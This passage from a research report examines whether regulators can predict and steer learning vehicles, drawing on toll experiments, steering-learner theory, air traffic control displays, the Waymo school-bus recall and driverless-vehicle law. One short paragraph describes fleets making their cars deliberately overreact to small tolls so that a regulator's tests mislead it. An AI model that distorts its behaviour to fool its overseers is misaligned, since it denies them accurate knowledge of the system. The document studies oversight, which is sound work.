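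Traffic also makes it harder to check whether a warning was right, because the regulator's response can change the outcome, whereas guessing the number of dots doesn't change how many there are. If the regulator raises a road's toll after a jam warning and no jam follows, either the toll worked or the warning was false. Neuroscience News' *Learning Bias, Not Distrust* reports research on a related problem, in which people who ignore an algorithm's recommendations miss the chance to find out how accurate it is. Before letting staff act on forecasts, a traffic authority could learn more by recording them privately for a while and comparing them with what happened.

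People's enthusiasm for a forecasting tool is a poor guide to its value. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) let people buy stock-price forecasts from an algorithm, financial experts or other participants. Buyers were willing to pay most for the algorithm's forecasts and relied on them as much as on the experts', although the algorithm's were no better than the others. The article in The Parliament Magazine recommends randomised trials to find out whether human oversight of a high-risk system works. For such a trial, researchers would randomly assign regulators to work with or without warnings, which Shen and colleagues did not do.

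### Explanations for air traffic controllers

The closest recent work on displays for professional overseers comes from air traffic control. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to comment aloud as they watched two programs, Hawk and Falcon, direct aircraft in a simulation. Hawk followed rules and chose one instruction at a time, while Falcon calculated plans for many aircraft together.

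For any chosen aircraft, the display highlighted the other aircraft that limited its safe options. Unlike the red and yellow roads in the toll game, this gave the controllers a reason for the program's decisions. In one case, Hawk had treated a faster aircraft as a danger to the one ahead of it. The controllers saw that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, or one nautical mile every five minutes, and concluded that Hawk was too cautious.

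Falcon's display also showed the planned path of every aircraft. The controllers saw the benefit of complete plans but found Falcon harder to interpret, and one comment was that "it is a lot to interpret". Falcon was also a more complex program than Hawk, so its behaviour may have caused as much of the difficulty as the amount of information on the screen. Procter and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They collected the controllers' comments but did not test whether the displays helped anyone predict what a program would do next.

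*Ecological Approach to Increase Agent Transparency in Semi-Automated Air Traffic Control*, a thesis from Delft University of Technology, measured how well ten participants understood a route-planning program's decisions. They used a display that could show the constraints behind those decisions. When it showed more constraints, participants understood the decisions better and felt that they did. The display worked best when it started with the system's goal and then added the physical details. This supports the idea that people need to see causes, though the experiment was small.

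A busy regulator may not have time to read explanations. Zou, in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, finds that transparency can improve understanding but warns that time pressure and workload may limit its use. Some developers have therefore designed explanations for use after the event. The program in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) records each conflict between aircraft and the resolution it selected, so that controllers and instructors can replay the decisions step by step. For a toll authority, such a record might be more useful than a live warning, because staff could study delayed responses without having to act on them at the same time.

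An explanation can also look convincing without being informative. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) trained a program to steer one simulated aircraft around a no-fly zone. A bar chart showed how strongly each input affected the program's estimate of future rewards. The bars for the zone's coordinates grew as the aircraft approached the zone, which the researchers took as a sign that the program was concentrating on safety. But the zone they describe has a fixed position. If it never moved during training, the program could not learn the effect of a different position, and its sensitivity to those coordinates may reveal little about how it avoided the zone. The researchers did not test the chart with air traffic controllers.

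Road authorities would find it harder to build displays of this kind. The developers of the air traffic programs could look inside their own software, but a toll authority would depend on fleet owners for the same kind of information about their cars. If the cars kept learning, the owners would also have to keep updating that information, or staff would see explanations that were accurate only for the cars' past behavior.

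## Can learning make vehicles easier to steer?

A toll can balance traffic well only if the cars respond to congestion, and cars that learn do. This is the best argument against the claim that learning weakens a regulator's control. Pigou's example of two roads shows how this works. The wide road always takes an hour, and the narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the cars uses it. Suppose the regulator puts a toll t on the narrow road, measured in hours at the rate the cars use to trade money against time.

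### One toll, two kinds of car

Identical cars that ignore congestion compare only the narrow road's toll, t, with the hour it takes to use the wide road. They all take the narrow road when t is below 1 and the wide road when t is above 1. Every trip takes an hour either way, so no toll improves the traffic.

Cars that have learned the travel times settle into a split where travel time plus toll is the same on both roads, at x + t = 1. The share on the narrow road is then 1 − t, so the regulator can choose any split by choosing the toll. As before, a toll of 0.5 gives the best split. Small errors in the toll add little time, because the average trip in hours is 0.75 + (t − 0.5)². A toll of 0.4 or 0.6 adds only 36 seconds to the average trip.

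The contrast is less sharp if the cars differ from one another. Suppose the toll needed to move a congestion-blind car off the narrow road is spread evenly between 0.8 and 1.2 across cars, because owners value their time differently. A toll of 1 then splits the traffic in half from the first day on. The cars in the toll game also varied, since each drew new payoffs after every trip, and this probably helps explain why participants did so well with simple cars.

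But that split needs a more accurate toll. If the regulator charges 10 per cent too little, 75 per cent of the congestion-blind cars take the narrow road and the average trip rises to about 49 minutes. With learning cars, the same percentage error adds nine seconds to the average trip.

Learning cars also adjust when the road changes. Suppose roadworks make the narrow road take 2x hours instead of x. Under the same half-hour toll, learning cars settle with a quarter of the traffic on that road, which in this example is the new best split, and the average trip takes 52.5 minutes. The congestion-blind cars keep splitting evenly, so their average trip takes an hour until somebody changes the toll.

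All of this assumes that the learning cars' choices settle. Suppose instead that all the cars choose at once, each looking only at yesterday's travel time. If 60 per cent took the narrow road yesterday, it now seems to take 1.1 hours with the toll counted as time, so every car takes the other road. The next day the narrow road seems to take half an hour, so every car returns to it. Each trip takes an hour, as it did without the toll. More cautious learners can overshoot too. The best toll splits the traffic evenly, and the two-road model in the chaos studies becomes unstable most easily at an even split.

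### What a regulator can count on

A regulator who cannot see a fleet's software may still be able to assume that it learns competently. Game theorists measure how well a learner does by its regret, the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by sticking to the single best choice throughout. A learner is called no-regret if its average regret per day shrinks towards zero. If total regret grows with the square root of time, for example, it is 10 after 100 days and 100 after 10,000 days, so the daily average falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

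A limit on a learning car's regret lets the regulator work out how often the car could take the wrong route. Suppose payoffs run from 0 to 1 and a toll makes one route better than every other by at least 0.1 every day. Each day on another route then adds at least 0.1 to the car's regret. If its regret after 10,000 days is at most 100, it has taken other routes on at most 1,000 of them. This holds whatever algorithm the car uses. A congestion-blind car has no such limit and can keep taking a worse route indefinitely. But the regulator can't tell from the limit on which days a learning car will take another route, so the limit is more useful for predicting long-run averages than tomorrow's traffic.

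*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) builds on this reasoning to prove that a leader who repeatedly plays a game against one no-regret learner can earn almost the Stackelberg value per round. The Stackelberg value is what the leader would earn by publicly committing to a strategy and letting a perfectly rational opponent respond. The leader pays the learner nothing, but has to know both players' payoffs to find the right strategy. The result also requires that none of the learner's options is always matched or beaten by some mixture of its other options.

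Many common learning algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they nearly always choose whatever has earned the most so far. Deng and colleagues point out that a leader, such as a toll authority, can predict such a learner's next move from the total each option has earned. A long history of tolls would then matter only through a few totals, which weakens the argument that history makes learning cars too complicated to predict. In practice, though, a toll authority does not see those totals, and it faces thousands of learners that affect one another's travel times.

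A leader can earn more than the Stackelberg value from a mean-based learner in some games where the learner has three or more options. Fleet owners might therefore choose software that is harder to exploit. Deng and colleagues proved that this extra gain disappears if the learner meets a stricter standard, which requires that it could not have done better by replacing every use of one option with another.

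### Steering a group, and what it costs

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, studied a mediator that tries to bring a group of learners to a chosen equilibrium. The mediator knows the game and an upper limit on each learner's regret, watches what the learners do, and can pay them but not fine them. The equilibrium must already exist without payments, so the theorem does not cover the even split on Pigou's roads, which lasts only as long as the toll does.

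It fits the network with 22 drivers better. There, a mediator could try to move everyone from the slower equilibrium to the faster one by offering a small bonus for taking the short road, plus compensation for any driver who took it while others did not. Once everyone had switched, the mediator would pay only the bonus.

Zhang and colleagues proved that no fixed total budget is enough for every game, because the players can outlast it and return to the worse equilibrium without much regret. But the average payment per round can shrink towards zero if the total can keep growing. For two players whose regret is the square root of the number of rounds, the formula guarantees that both the average payment and the distance from the target fall below 0.1 only after about 10 million rounds, or 28,000 years of daily commuting, when the game's payoffs run from 0 to 1. The researchers did not try to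 make the bound tight, so real learners may move much sooner, but the theorem does not guarantee that they will.

A regulator may also be unable to rely on a limit on regret. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) considered agents whose next strategy depends only on their current strategy and rewards. The mediator knows the game and has a finite list of learning rules that includes the true one, but it does not know which rule that is and has only one attempt at steering. The researchers proved that steering can succeed if the mediator can identify the rule and still reach the target in the remaining time.

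The test used two simulated players who do best if both cooperate but can get stuck in a worse equilibrium. The players' average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0. The table shows how often the mediator got them close to the best outcome, with the average total payment in brackets.

| What the mediator assumed | True rate 0.7 | True rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rate is 0.7 | 99% (10.6) | 100% (8.2) |
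| Rate is 1.0 | 13% (7.6) | 100% (5.6) |
| Either is possible, to be judged from behaviour | 87% (10.5) | 99% (6.1) |

A mediator who mistook slow learners for fast ones paid too little and usually failed, while one who made the opposite mistake only wasted money. Learning agents could therefore be steered, but a moderate error about their learning speed could ruin the result. A toll authority would probably know less than this mediator did, because it could not be sure that its list of candidate rules included the right one.

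Huang and colleagues also simulated ten agents, some of which might be greedy and learn more slowly when payments were high in order to collect more of them. A program that chose payments to reveal each agent's type identified nearly all of the agents within 30 steps, whereas random payments took more than 300. When payments were too small, greedy agents behaved like the others and could not be identified. A cautious regulator who makes only small toll changes could miss similar differences between fleets.

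Fleets might also resist the test. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) notes that a learner can accept limited regret to counter a leader who is exploring its behaviour. For example, an owner who wanted low tolls could make its cars overreact to small tolls while the authority was experimenting. The cars would still count as no-regret learners if the losses stayed small enough.

### People against learning algorithms

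The mediators in these studies were computer programs or mathematical ideals. In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) tested whether people can influence a learning algorithm without knowing what it is. Across internet and laboratory versions, 681 people each played a firm competing with one computer-run firm for 40 rounds. Many played again, adding 580 repeat games.

In each round, both firms chose how much to produce, and the price fell by one for every unit either firm made. At equilibrium, each firm makes 36 units and earns 1,296. But if a person commits to 54 units, a rival that responds in its own interest cuts back to 27, and the person earns 1,458. The participants knew the profit formula and saw how much the computer produced after every round, but they did not know which of five learning algorithms they faced.

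The table shows average output in the main internet version.

| Computer's algorithm | How it chose its output | People | Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | Best reply to the person's last output | 52.0 | 27.8 |
| Trial and error | Kept moving in the same direction while profit rose | 49.0 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Favoured outputs that had earned well | 47.5 | 35.7 |
| Fictitious play | Best reply to the person's whole record | 46.1 | 31.9 |
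| Imitation | Copied whichever firm had just earned more | 46.4 | 48.4 |

Against four of the algorithms, people produced a lot and the computer reduced its output. The 50 people who played for money in the laboratory showed the same pattern, though they were less aggressive. The exception was imitation, which copied high output, so both sides overproduced. First-time players earned on average less than half as much against it as against best response, trial and error or fictitious play.

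People could earn more against a computer that learned than against one that always produced 36 units, which would have limited them to 1,296 a round. Most people needed practice to do so, however. First-time players averaged slightly less than 1,296 against best response, trial and error, and fictitious play, while returning players averaged more than 1,296 against best response and fictitious play.

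One participant exploited the best-response computer by repeating a cycle of roughly 108, 70, 54 and 42 units. Choosing 108 units lost the participant a little but drove the computer out of the market for the next round. The participant then made good profits for three rounds while the computer recovered. The cycle earns an expected 1,520 a round, close to the 1,522 earned by the best possible four-round cycle.

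Dürsch and colleagues also simulated a player who could forecast the computer's next output perfectly but ignored how its own choices would affect later rounds. Returning participants earned more than this player against the best-response, trial-and-error and reinforcement-learning algorithms. Luck helped some of the top scorers, especially against reinforcement learning, which sometimes got stuck at a low output. Still, people could earn more by shaping the algorithm's future behaviour than by only predicting its next output.

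This is the best human evidence that learning can increase an outsider's influence, but a toll regulator's job is harder than the participants' was. They faced one opponent, knew how profits worked and saw exactly what their opponent did. Those who returned did so voluntarily, so they may have been keener or better at the game than those who left. The baseline was also an opponent that never responds, whereas the simple cars in the toll game did respond to tolls.

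### Handing the toll to a program

If steering depends on patience and accurate measurement, a program might do it better than a person. A simple rule known as delta-tolling works like this:

1. Measure how long the road takes now and subtract the time it takes when empty.
2. Multiply this delay by a fixed number to get a target toll.
3. Move the current toll part of the way towards the target, then repeat.

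On Pigou's narrow road, the delay is x hours when a share x of the cars use it, so a multiplier of 1 gives a target toll of x. At a toll of t, learning cars settle at a share of 1 − t. The toll and the share stop changing only when both equal 0.5, so the program can find the best toll without a model of how the cars learn. Someone still has to choose the multiplier, which depends on the value of time and on how steeply delay grows. If the delay were x⁴ hours, the right multiplier would be 4.

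Someone also has to choose how fast the toll adjusts. In the example below, all cars start on the narrow road. Each day, the share of cars on that road moves 90 per cent of the way towards the equilibrium for the previous day's toll. The automatic tolls start at zero and respond to the previous day's traffic, moving either 10 or 90 per cent of the way to their target.

| Day | Share on narrow road, fixed half-hour toll | Share, slow automatic toll | Share, fast automatic toll |
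|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 91% | 19% |
| 3 | 50% | 82% | 3% |
| 4 | 50% | 75% | 66% |
| 5 | 50% | 69% | 92% |
| 10 | 50% | 55% | 58% |

The fixed toll works best here, but only because the regulator already knew the right amount. The slow program finds it within a couple of weeks. The fast program and the cars keep reacting to each other's latest changes, so traffic swings between the two roads before gradually settling. The cars and the program each follow sensible rules, but the interaction between them causes the swings.

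Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, simulated a regulator that itself learns. In the model, which does not represent traffic, 240 agents on a network choose between loyal, moderate and radical behaviour, and the regulator punishes them using outdated information. Itkin counted a run as "runaway" if the radical share rose above 40 per cent at any time in the second half of the run.

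With learning agents and a regulator of constant strength, 32 per cent of runs were runaway, 32 per cent oscillated and 36 per cent were stable. When the regulator learned how strongly to act, runaway runs fell to 20 per cent, while oscillating and stable runs each rose to 40 per cent. Each set had 50 runs, and Itkin calls the result suggestive because the confidence interval for the fall in runaway runs includes zero. If the effect is real, the learning regulator made the worst failures less common but made few additional runs stable.

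The same simulation partly supports the case for learning agents. When the regulator's information was eight steps old, 96 per cent of runs were runaway with agents that reacted immediately and had no memory, compared with 32 per cent with learning agents. Itkin attributes this to learning agents remembering past punishment and not exploiting every quiet moment. Without any delay, however, the memoryless agents were always stable, while the learning agents often were not. A third group of agents ignored the regulator and produced no runaway runs at any delay, which shows that a system can be stable without being steerable.

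Another approach is to design a controller that does not need to predict what people will do. Inoue and Gupta (2018), in *"Weak" Control for Human-in-the-loop Systems*, describe a controller that lets people choose freely from a set of permitted actions. They proved that the system stays stable whatever people choose, as long as the physical system is stable by itself and the controller has an accurate model of it. Giving people more freedom can make performance worse. A road authority might apply this idea by capping how many cars enter a road each hour, but a toll alone would not work because it cannot enforce the cap.

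Automating the toll would free staff from guessing how cars will respond to each change, but to decide when to step in, they would still need to understand how the tolling program and the cars affect each other. On day two of the example, the fast program charges the equivalent of 59 minutes for a road that only 19 per cent of the cars are using. A supervisor who didn't know that the toll reflected the previous day's traffic might think the program was broken and switch it off.

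This problem is easier to manage if the tolling rule is fixed. The authority owns the program, so staff can read the rule, replay its decisions and test other settings in simulation, which they cannot do with a private fleet's software. If the program kept learning, its response to the same traffic could change from month to month, and staff would lose part of that advantage. The authority could at least freeze its own program while staff worked out what the cars were doing.

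## How far does the problem arise on real roads today?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, trains its software away from the road and installs it in releases. Between releases, its cars are closer to frozen software than to the adaptive cars of the toll game. But a release can change the whole fleet's behaviour in ways nobody predicted, as Waymo found in 2025 when its cars began to drive past stopped school buses.

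### What learns, and when

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) describes the company's software as "constantly learning", but says the company checks safety-relevant updates against twelve criteria before deployment. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides the work among a Driver, which controls the car, a Simulator, which trains and tests the Driver, and a Critic, which evaluates its driving. The simulated traffic reacts to the Driver, which Waymo (2026) considers essential for using reinforcement learning. The Critic looks for poor driving both on real roads and in simulation. Gravell's *Waymo AI*, a personal summary of the company's account, adds that Waymo derives the small models on board from larger ones.

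A trip in Texas can therefore affect how the whole fleet drives, but only after the company has trained, checked and installed a new version. This is one company's description of its own practice, and other fleets may work differently.

Navigation apps are harder to classify. An app may recommend a new route because a road has just filled up, because its developers have released new software, or because it has learned from past trips. An authority that sees only the resulting traffic cannot easily tell which of these happened.

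The word "adaptive" causes similar confusion with traffic lights. Box (2014), in *Supervised learning from human performance at the computationally hard problem*, tested two widely used systems, MOVA for single junctions and SCOOT for small networks. Both sense traffic with metal detectors buried in the road and adjust the lights to suit. This does not require learning, just as the simple cars did not need to learn to respond to tolls. Researchers had also built signal controllers that used reinforcement learning, but cities had not adopted them by 2014. The one that Box tested trained for 260 simulated hours on a single junction and 780 on a small network to reach the performance he reported. His paper is too old to show what cities have installed since.

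### School buses and a safety agency

Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped but drove on too early. The company explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety agency.

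The software already had a feature to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car moved off. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the release, so the fault came from the way it interacted with the new predictions.

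| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release is in broad use |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first case it later links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |

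An agency with an accurate model of the cars in August would have had a wrong one by late September, even if the software learned nothing while driving. Even Waymo, which could inspect and test the code, released the version without catching the fault. It is unclear from the filing whether the new prediction method relied on machine learning, so learning may not have caused the problem. An engineer's change to a hand-written rule could have had the same effect.

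NHTSA had much less information. The agency told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve new vehicle technology in advance and that manufacturers certify their own vehicles (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025). Its investigation began with a report about a single car. It had no count of similar incidents, but judged that earlier ones were likely, partly because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

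Much of the count came from cameras on the buses. Austin's school district, Austin ISD, reported 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that software updates were in place. The fix did not reach every car until 17 November, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old version. Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, then had to ask Waymo by email whether it had developed a suitable fix.

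The violations continued after the whole fleet had the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 in Austin by mid-January 2026. Federal investigators also began investigating a case from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

NHTSA later opened a second inquiry to find out whether the fix had worked. The agency found that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. In Austin's count to January, however, only about ten of the 24 violations came after the letter of 5 November, so NHTSA must have included later cases or cases from other places, or counted differently. Its inquiry also covers the causes of the later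 incidents, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, so the August fault may not have been the only one.

Waymo answered that it had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a car can break the law without the police citing it, and the period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run.

An overseer has to wait a while after an update to learn whether it worked. Suppose violations occur independently at Austin's early rate of 1.5 a week. If a fix did nothing, about 22 per cent of weeks would still pass without a violation. Four such weeks in a row would follow a useless fix only about once in 400 times, so they would be good evidence of some improvement. But if the fix had only halved the rate, four weeks without a violation would still occur about 5 per cent of the time.

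The fault and its repair both spread quickly because of the fleet's scale. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Waymo's safety chief told a local television station that the cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. A fault that appears in one encounter in a thousand could produce violations every week while rarely showing up in a test. Because all the cars ran the same system, one update could reach the whole fleet in 12 days.

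The school districts had almost no regulatory power. Those in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides while children were travelling to and from school. Overseers who can't change the cars may have to change what people do around them. Atlanta, for example, told its bus drivers to take extra care if they saw a Waymo near a stop.

### A wrong answer from the control room

One of the later incidents directly involved a human overseer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, gives the preliminary facts in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin came towards a school bus that was picking up children. The Waymo was the first vehicle travelling in its direction to stop.

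The car then sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

The system detected a possible stopped bus and referred the decision to a human assistant, as many proposals for human oversight recommend. On the facts released so far, the assistant's mistake led to the violation. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, which could lie in the picture the assistant saw, the time available, the training or the wording of the question.

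The assistant's main task was to recognise a bus and its signals, so the incident is only weak evidence about how well people predict automated vehicles. It would involve a failure of prediction if the assistant did not realise that answering "No" would send the car past the bus. School Bus Fleet reports that a US Senate investigation has also raised concerns about how driverless-car companies use remote assistants.

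Outside investigations may finish too late to help people predict how the current cars will behave. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo will probably have changed its software several times by then.

Staff who run traffic signals have a different difficulty, because they may not know the rules the signals follow. The makers of MOVA and SCOOT gave Box working copies to connect to his simulation, but the exact algorithms are proprietary and he did not know them. He could still observe what the systems did in any traffic he chose to simulate. A control room with the same access could learn to predict its signals fairly well, but it would struggle to explain a particular decision to a resident who complained about it.

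Box also found that a person could control the lights very well. He recorded one skilled player's choices in a computer game and trained a program to imitate them. In simulation, the program produced shorter and less variable delays than MOVA, SCOOT and the reinforcement-learning controller. The player could see the vehicles moving through the network and set the signals directly. A regulator who has to influence privately owned cars through prices has neither advantage.

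### Navigation apps and a road authority

A town has more power over its streets than a school district has over a taxi fleet. In January 2018, Leonia, a small New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 side streets to non-residents at rush hour because navigation apps had been sending commuters through the town to avoid queues for the bridge. A state judge struck down the closures later that year.

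An app that follows a fixed rule could have caused Leonia's problem without any learning, because it will send drivers down a side street whenever that street becomes the fastest way to the bridge. This is hard for a town to manage because many drivers receive similar advice at once, and officials cannot tell how the app will redirect them when conditions change. With a forecast from the app's owner, Leonia could have estimated where the traffic would go next before it closed any streets.

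A closure is also a much cruder tool than the tolls in the simulation. It can keep through traffic off a street without anyone knowing how drivers trade time against money. But the authority learns little about what each closure achieved if it closes 60 streets at once.

### What the law requires

In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The regulation requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life, according to UN News (2026). They must also monitor how their vehicles perform on the road and report the results.

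The session records published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, describe an approach that relies more on safety management and in-service reporting than on tests with a fixed pass mark. This suits software that changes, because a test result applies only to the version tested and monitoring can reveal that a later version behaves differently.

Draft UN guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs recommends that updates to AI functions should not significantly change certified functions without renewed certification. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* records that a UN working party had taken the view by 2022 that a new version of AI software needs approval if the software affects a vehicle's approval. A car that revised its own driving rules every day would fit badly into such a system, so manufacturers have a reason to do the learning off the road and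 install the results in batches.

It is less clear how large a change should trigger a new approval. In May 2026, a list of the UN group's further work published by GlobalAutoRegs still included system updates and their thresholds. The August fault shows why a threshold is hard to set. An engineer might have described the change as an improvement to predictions about other road users, with no sign that it would affect how the car obeys a stop arm.

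The United States relies more on correcting problems after they occur. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and fix it. In a letter about another recall, Ansley, the agency's head of recall management, reminded Waymo that it must then file eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. When a fleet updates itself, the repair can come before the legal process. Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix more than three weeks before it filed the recall.

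Driverless-car companies must also report certain crashes to NHTSA. When a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company told NHTSA that the injuries were minor, and the agency opened an investigation. But a rule that only requires companies to report crashes can miss early signs of a dangerous change in behaviour, such as a car illegally passing a school bus without hitting anyone.

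The European Union's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it is a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that its overseers can understand its abilities and limits, notice unexpected performance, override its output and stop it. For systems that keep learning in use, Article 15 requires developers to reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort later learning, which is a narrower aim than keeping the system predictable to an outsider. Under Article 43, changes that the developer specified at the first assessment do not require another assessment. The EU's 2026 Omnibus law postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

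These articles would not cover most of the situations in the toll experiments. Separate EU law on vehicle approval governs the cars, and a program that sets tolls to reduce congestion would probably not count as a safety component. Where Article 14 applies, it concerns people who can stop the system they oversee, and a toll authority cannot stop a private fleet.

In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company responsible for how its vehicles drive. The government can monitor the vehicles in use and suspend or withdraw the company's authorisation. It plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

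All these rules focus on safety, so a toll authority could read every crash and violation report without learning how a fleet's software weighs money against travel time.

### What meaningful human control asks for

The remote assistant in Michigan had real influence over the car, but the car still broke the law. Calvert and colleagues in Delft have tried to define what control requires beyond influence. They trace the phrase "meaningful human control" to the debate about autonomous weapons and apply the concept to traffic through two conditions called tracking and tracing.

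They use "tracking" to mean that the system responds to human reasons, whether specific, such as a passenger's wish for a smooth ride, or general, such as not injuring people. Waymo's cars failed this condition when they left a stopped school bus too early. They were responding to a legitimate reason, keeping out of the bus's way, but the children's safety should have taken priority. The fix gave it that priority. A person watching the car might have stopped it if they were quick enough, but would not have changed how it ranked the two reasons.

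Tracing requires at least one person to understand the system and their own responsibility for it. The NTSB has not yet published the facts needed to judge whether the remote assistant met this requirement, such as what the assistant knew about how the car would use the answer.

Formal responsibility is not enough if the person cannot carry it out. Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, argue that people often receive formal control that they lack the mental capacity to exercise. For example, a driver who has little to do will almost inevitably become inattentive. Calvert and colleagues cite research in which drivers needed between 2 and 26 seconds to take over from an automated vehicle. At 35 miles an hour, the speed limit on the road where the Austin incident happened, a car covers about 31 metres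 in 2 seconds and 407 metres in 26.

An overseer can also lose control when nobody has explained a change to them. Calvert and colleagues cite the two Boeing Max crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. The pilots did not know that the aircraft had a new automatic control system and could not intervene successfully. A traffic authority that learns about a software release from its effects on the road is in a similar position, though less is usually at stake at any one moment.

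Making automated vehicles predictable can create other problems. Mecacci and colleagues discuss a proposal to make the cars imitate human drivers, whose behavior other people already know how to read. But if most drivers speed on a certain road, the cars would speed there too, and a software designer would in effect have relaxed a law that elected legislators made. If the cars instead always stop for pedestrians, people may learn to step out in front of them.

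Mecacci and colleagues respond by asking who should control which part of the system. For routes and tolls, an elected authority might decide how much congestion is acceptable, fleet engineers might ensure that the cars respond to prices, and trained staff might watch for changes in that response. None of them would need to steer a car. The theory is less useful for judging whether such an arrangement is good enough, since Calvert and colleagues describe it as a philosophy of control, not an operational method. It sets conditions but does not specify how accurately the staff must be able to predict the traffic.

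### How real fleets differ from the simulated cars

In the best-documented safety case, prediction is easier in some respects than in the 2017 toll game and harder in others.

| | Toll game with adaptive cars | Waymo and the school buses |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between cars | Each had its own learning rate and travel-time estimates | All ran the same driving system |
| Changes in behaviour | After individual drives | When a new release reached the fleet |
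| What the overseer could see | Every car and the traffic on every road | Bus-camera footage, citations and company reports |
| Time needed to see the effect of a change | Seconds or minutes | Weeks or months |

Because cars in a fleet share software, an authority that oversees three fleets might need only three models instead of one for each car. But shared software also makes the cars' mistakes similar. A new routing program could move a whole fleet to another road on the same morning, the kind of simultaneous reaction that made traffic unstable in the two-road model.

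Real overseers can also collect evidence that the participants never had. They can compare traffic before and after a release, keep records for years and, if the law allows, demand an explanation from the company. In its filing, Waymo traced the fault to a specific version and change, which roadside observers could not have identified as clearly, however long they watched.

The slower pace gives staff time to study each intervention, time that many participants with unlimited power did not take. The fleets can also change in that time. Waymo replaced its faulty August release less than three months after installing it, so an authority that reviewed its tolls once a year could be judging the response of software the cars no longer use.

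## Which design choices keep learning vehicles understandable to the regulator?

Fleet owners could make their cars easier to understand by changing the software less often, using simpler rules or explaining each new version. The regulator could also get better at studying the cars from outside. Some of these choices make it easier to forecast where the cars will go, while others make it easier to infer their objectives. Shen and colleagues tested three related ideas in the toll game, where people acted as traffic regulators. They removed learning, limited how much the regulator could change the tolls, and gave the regulator forecasts of coming jams. The other choices are proposals or have evidence only from other settings.

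### Forecasting the cars and understanding them

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties of movement by whether the observer reasons from goal to action or from action to goal. A movement is predictable if it matches what someone who knows the robot's goal would expect. It is legible if someone who does not know the goal can quickly and confidently infer it from what the robot has done so far. The paper's models of both properties assume that observers expect a robot to pursue its goal efficiently.

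The researchers' experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. Suppose a robot arm reaches for one of two cups standing side by side. People expect a straight path, but for most of its length a straight path could lead to either cup. A path that swings out to one side looks odd but reveals the target sooner.

A similar gap can arise in route choice, where a fleet can be predictable but not legible. Suppose a bridge costs $2 more than the other way into town and saves 25 minutes. The fleet's software may value a minute at 10 cents or at 30 cents, but the saving is worth at least $2.50 either way, so the cars always take the bridge. After a year, officials can forecast tomorrow's routes perfectly and still have no evidence about which value the software uses. If they raise the extra cost to $3, the cars will stop using the bridge if the value is 10 cents and keep using it if the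 value is 30 cents.

Another fleet chooses between two roads whose delays depend on crashes and the weather. When one road costs $2 extra, the cars use it if it saves 25 minutes but not if it saves 15. Officials can infer that the software values a minute at between 8 and about 13 cents, and that if the extra charge were $4, the cars would not use the road unless it saved at least 30 minutes. This makes the fleet legible, but it is not predictable in the everyday sense, because officials cannot forecast tomorrow's routes without knowing where the next crash will be.

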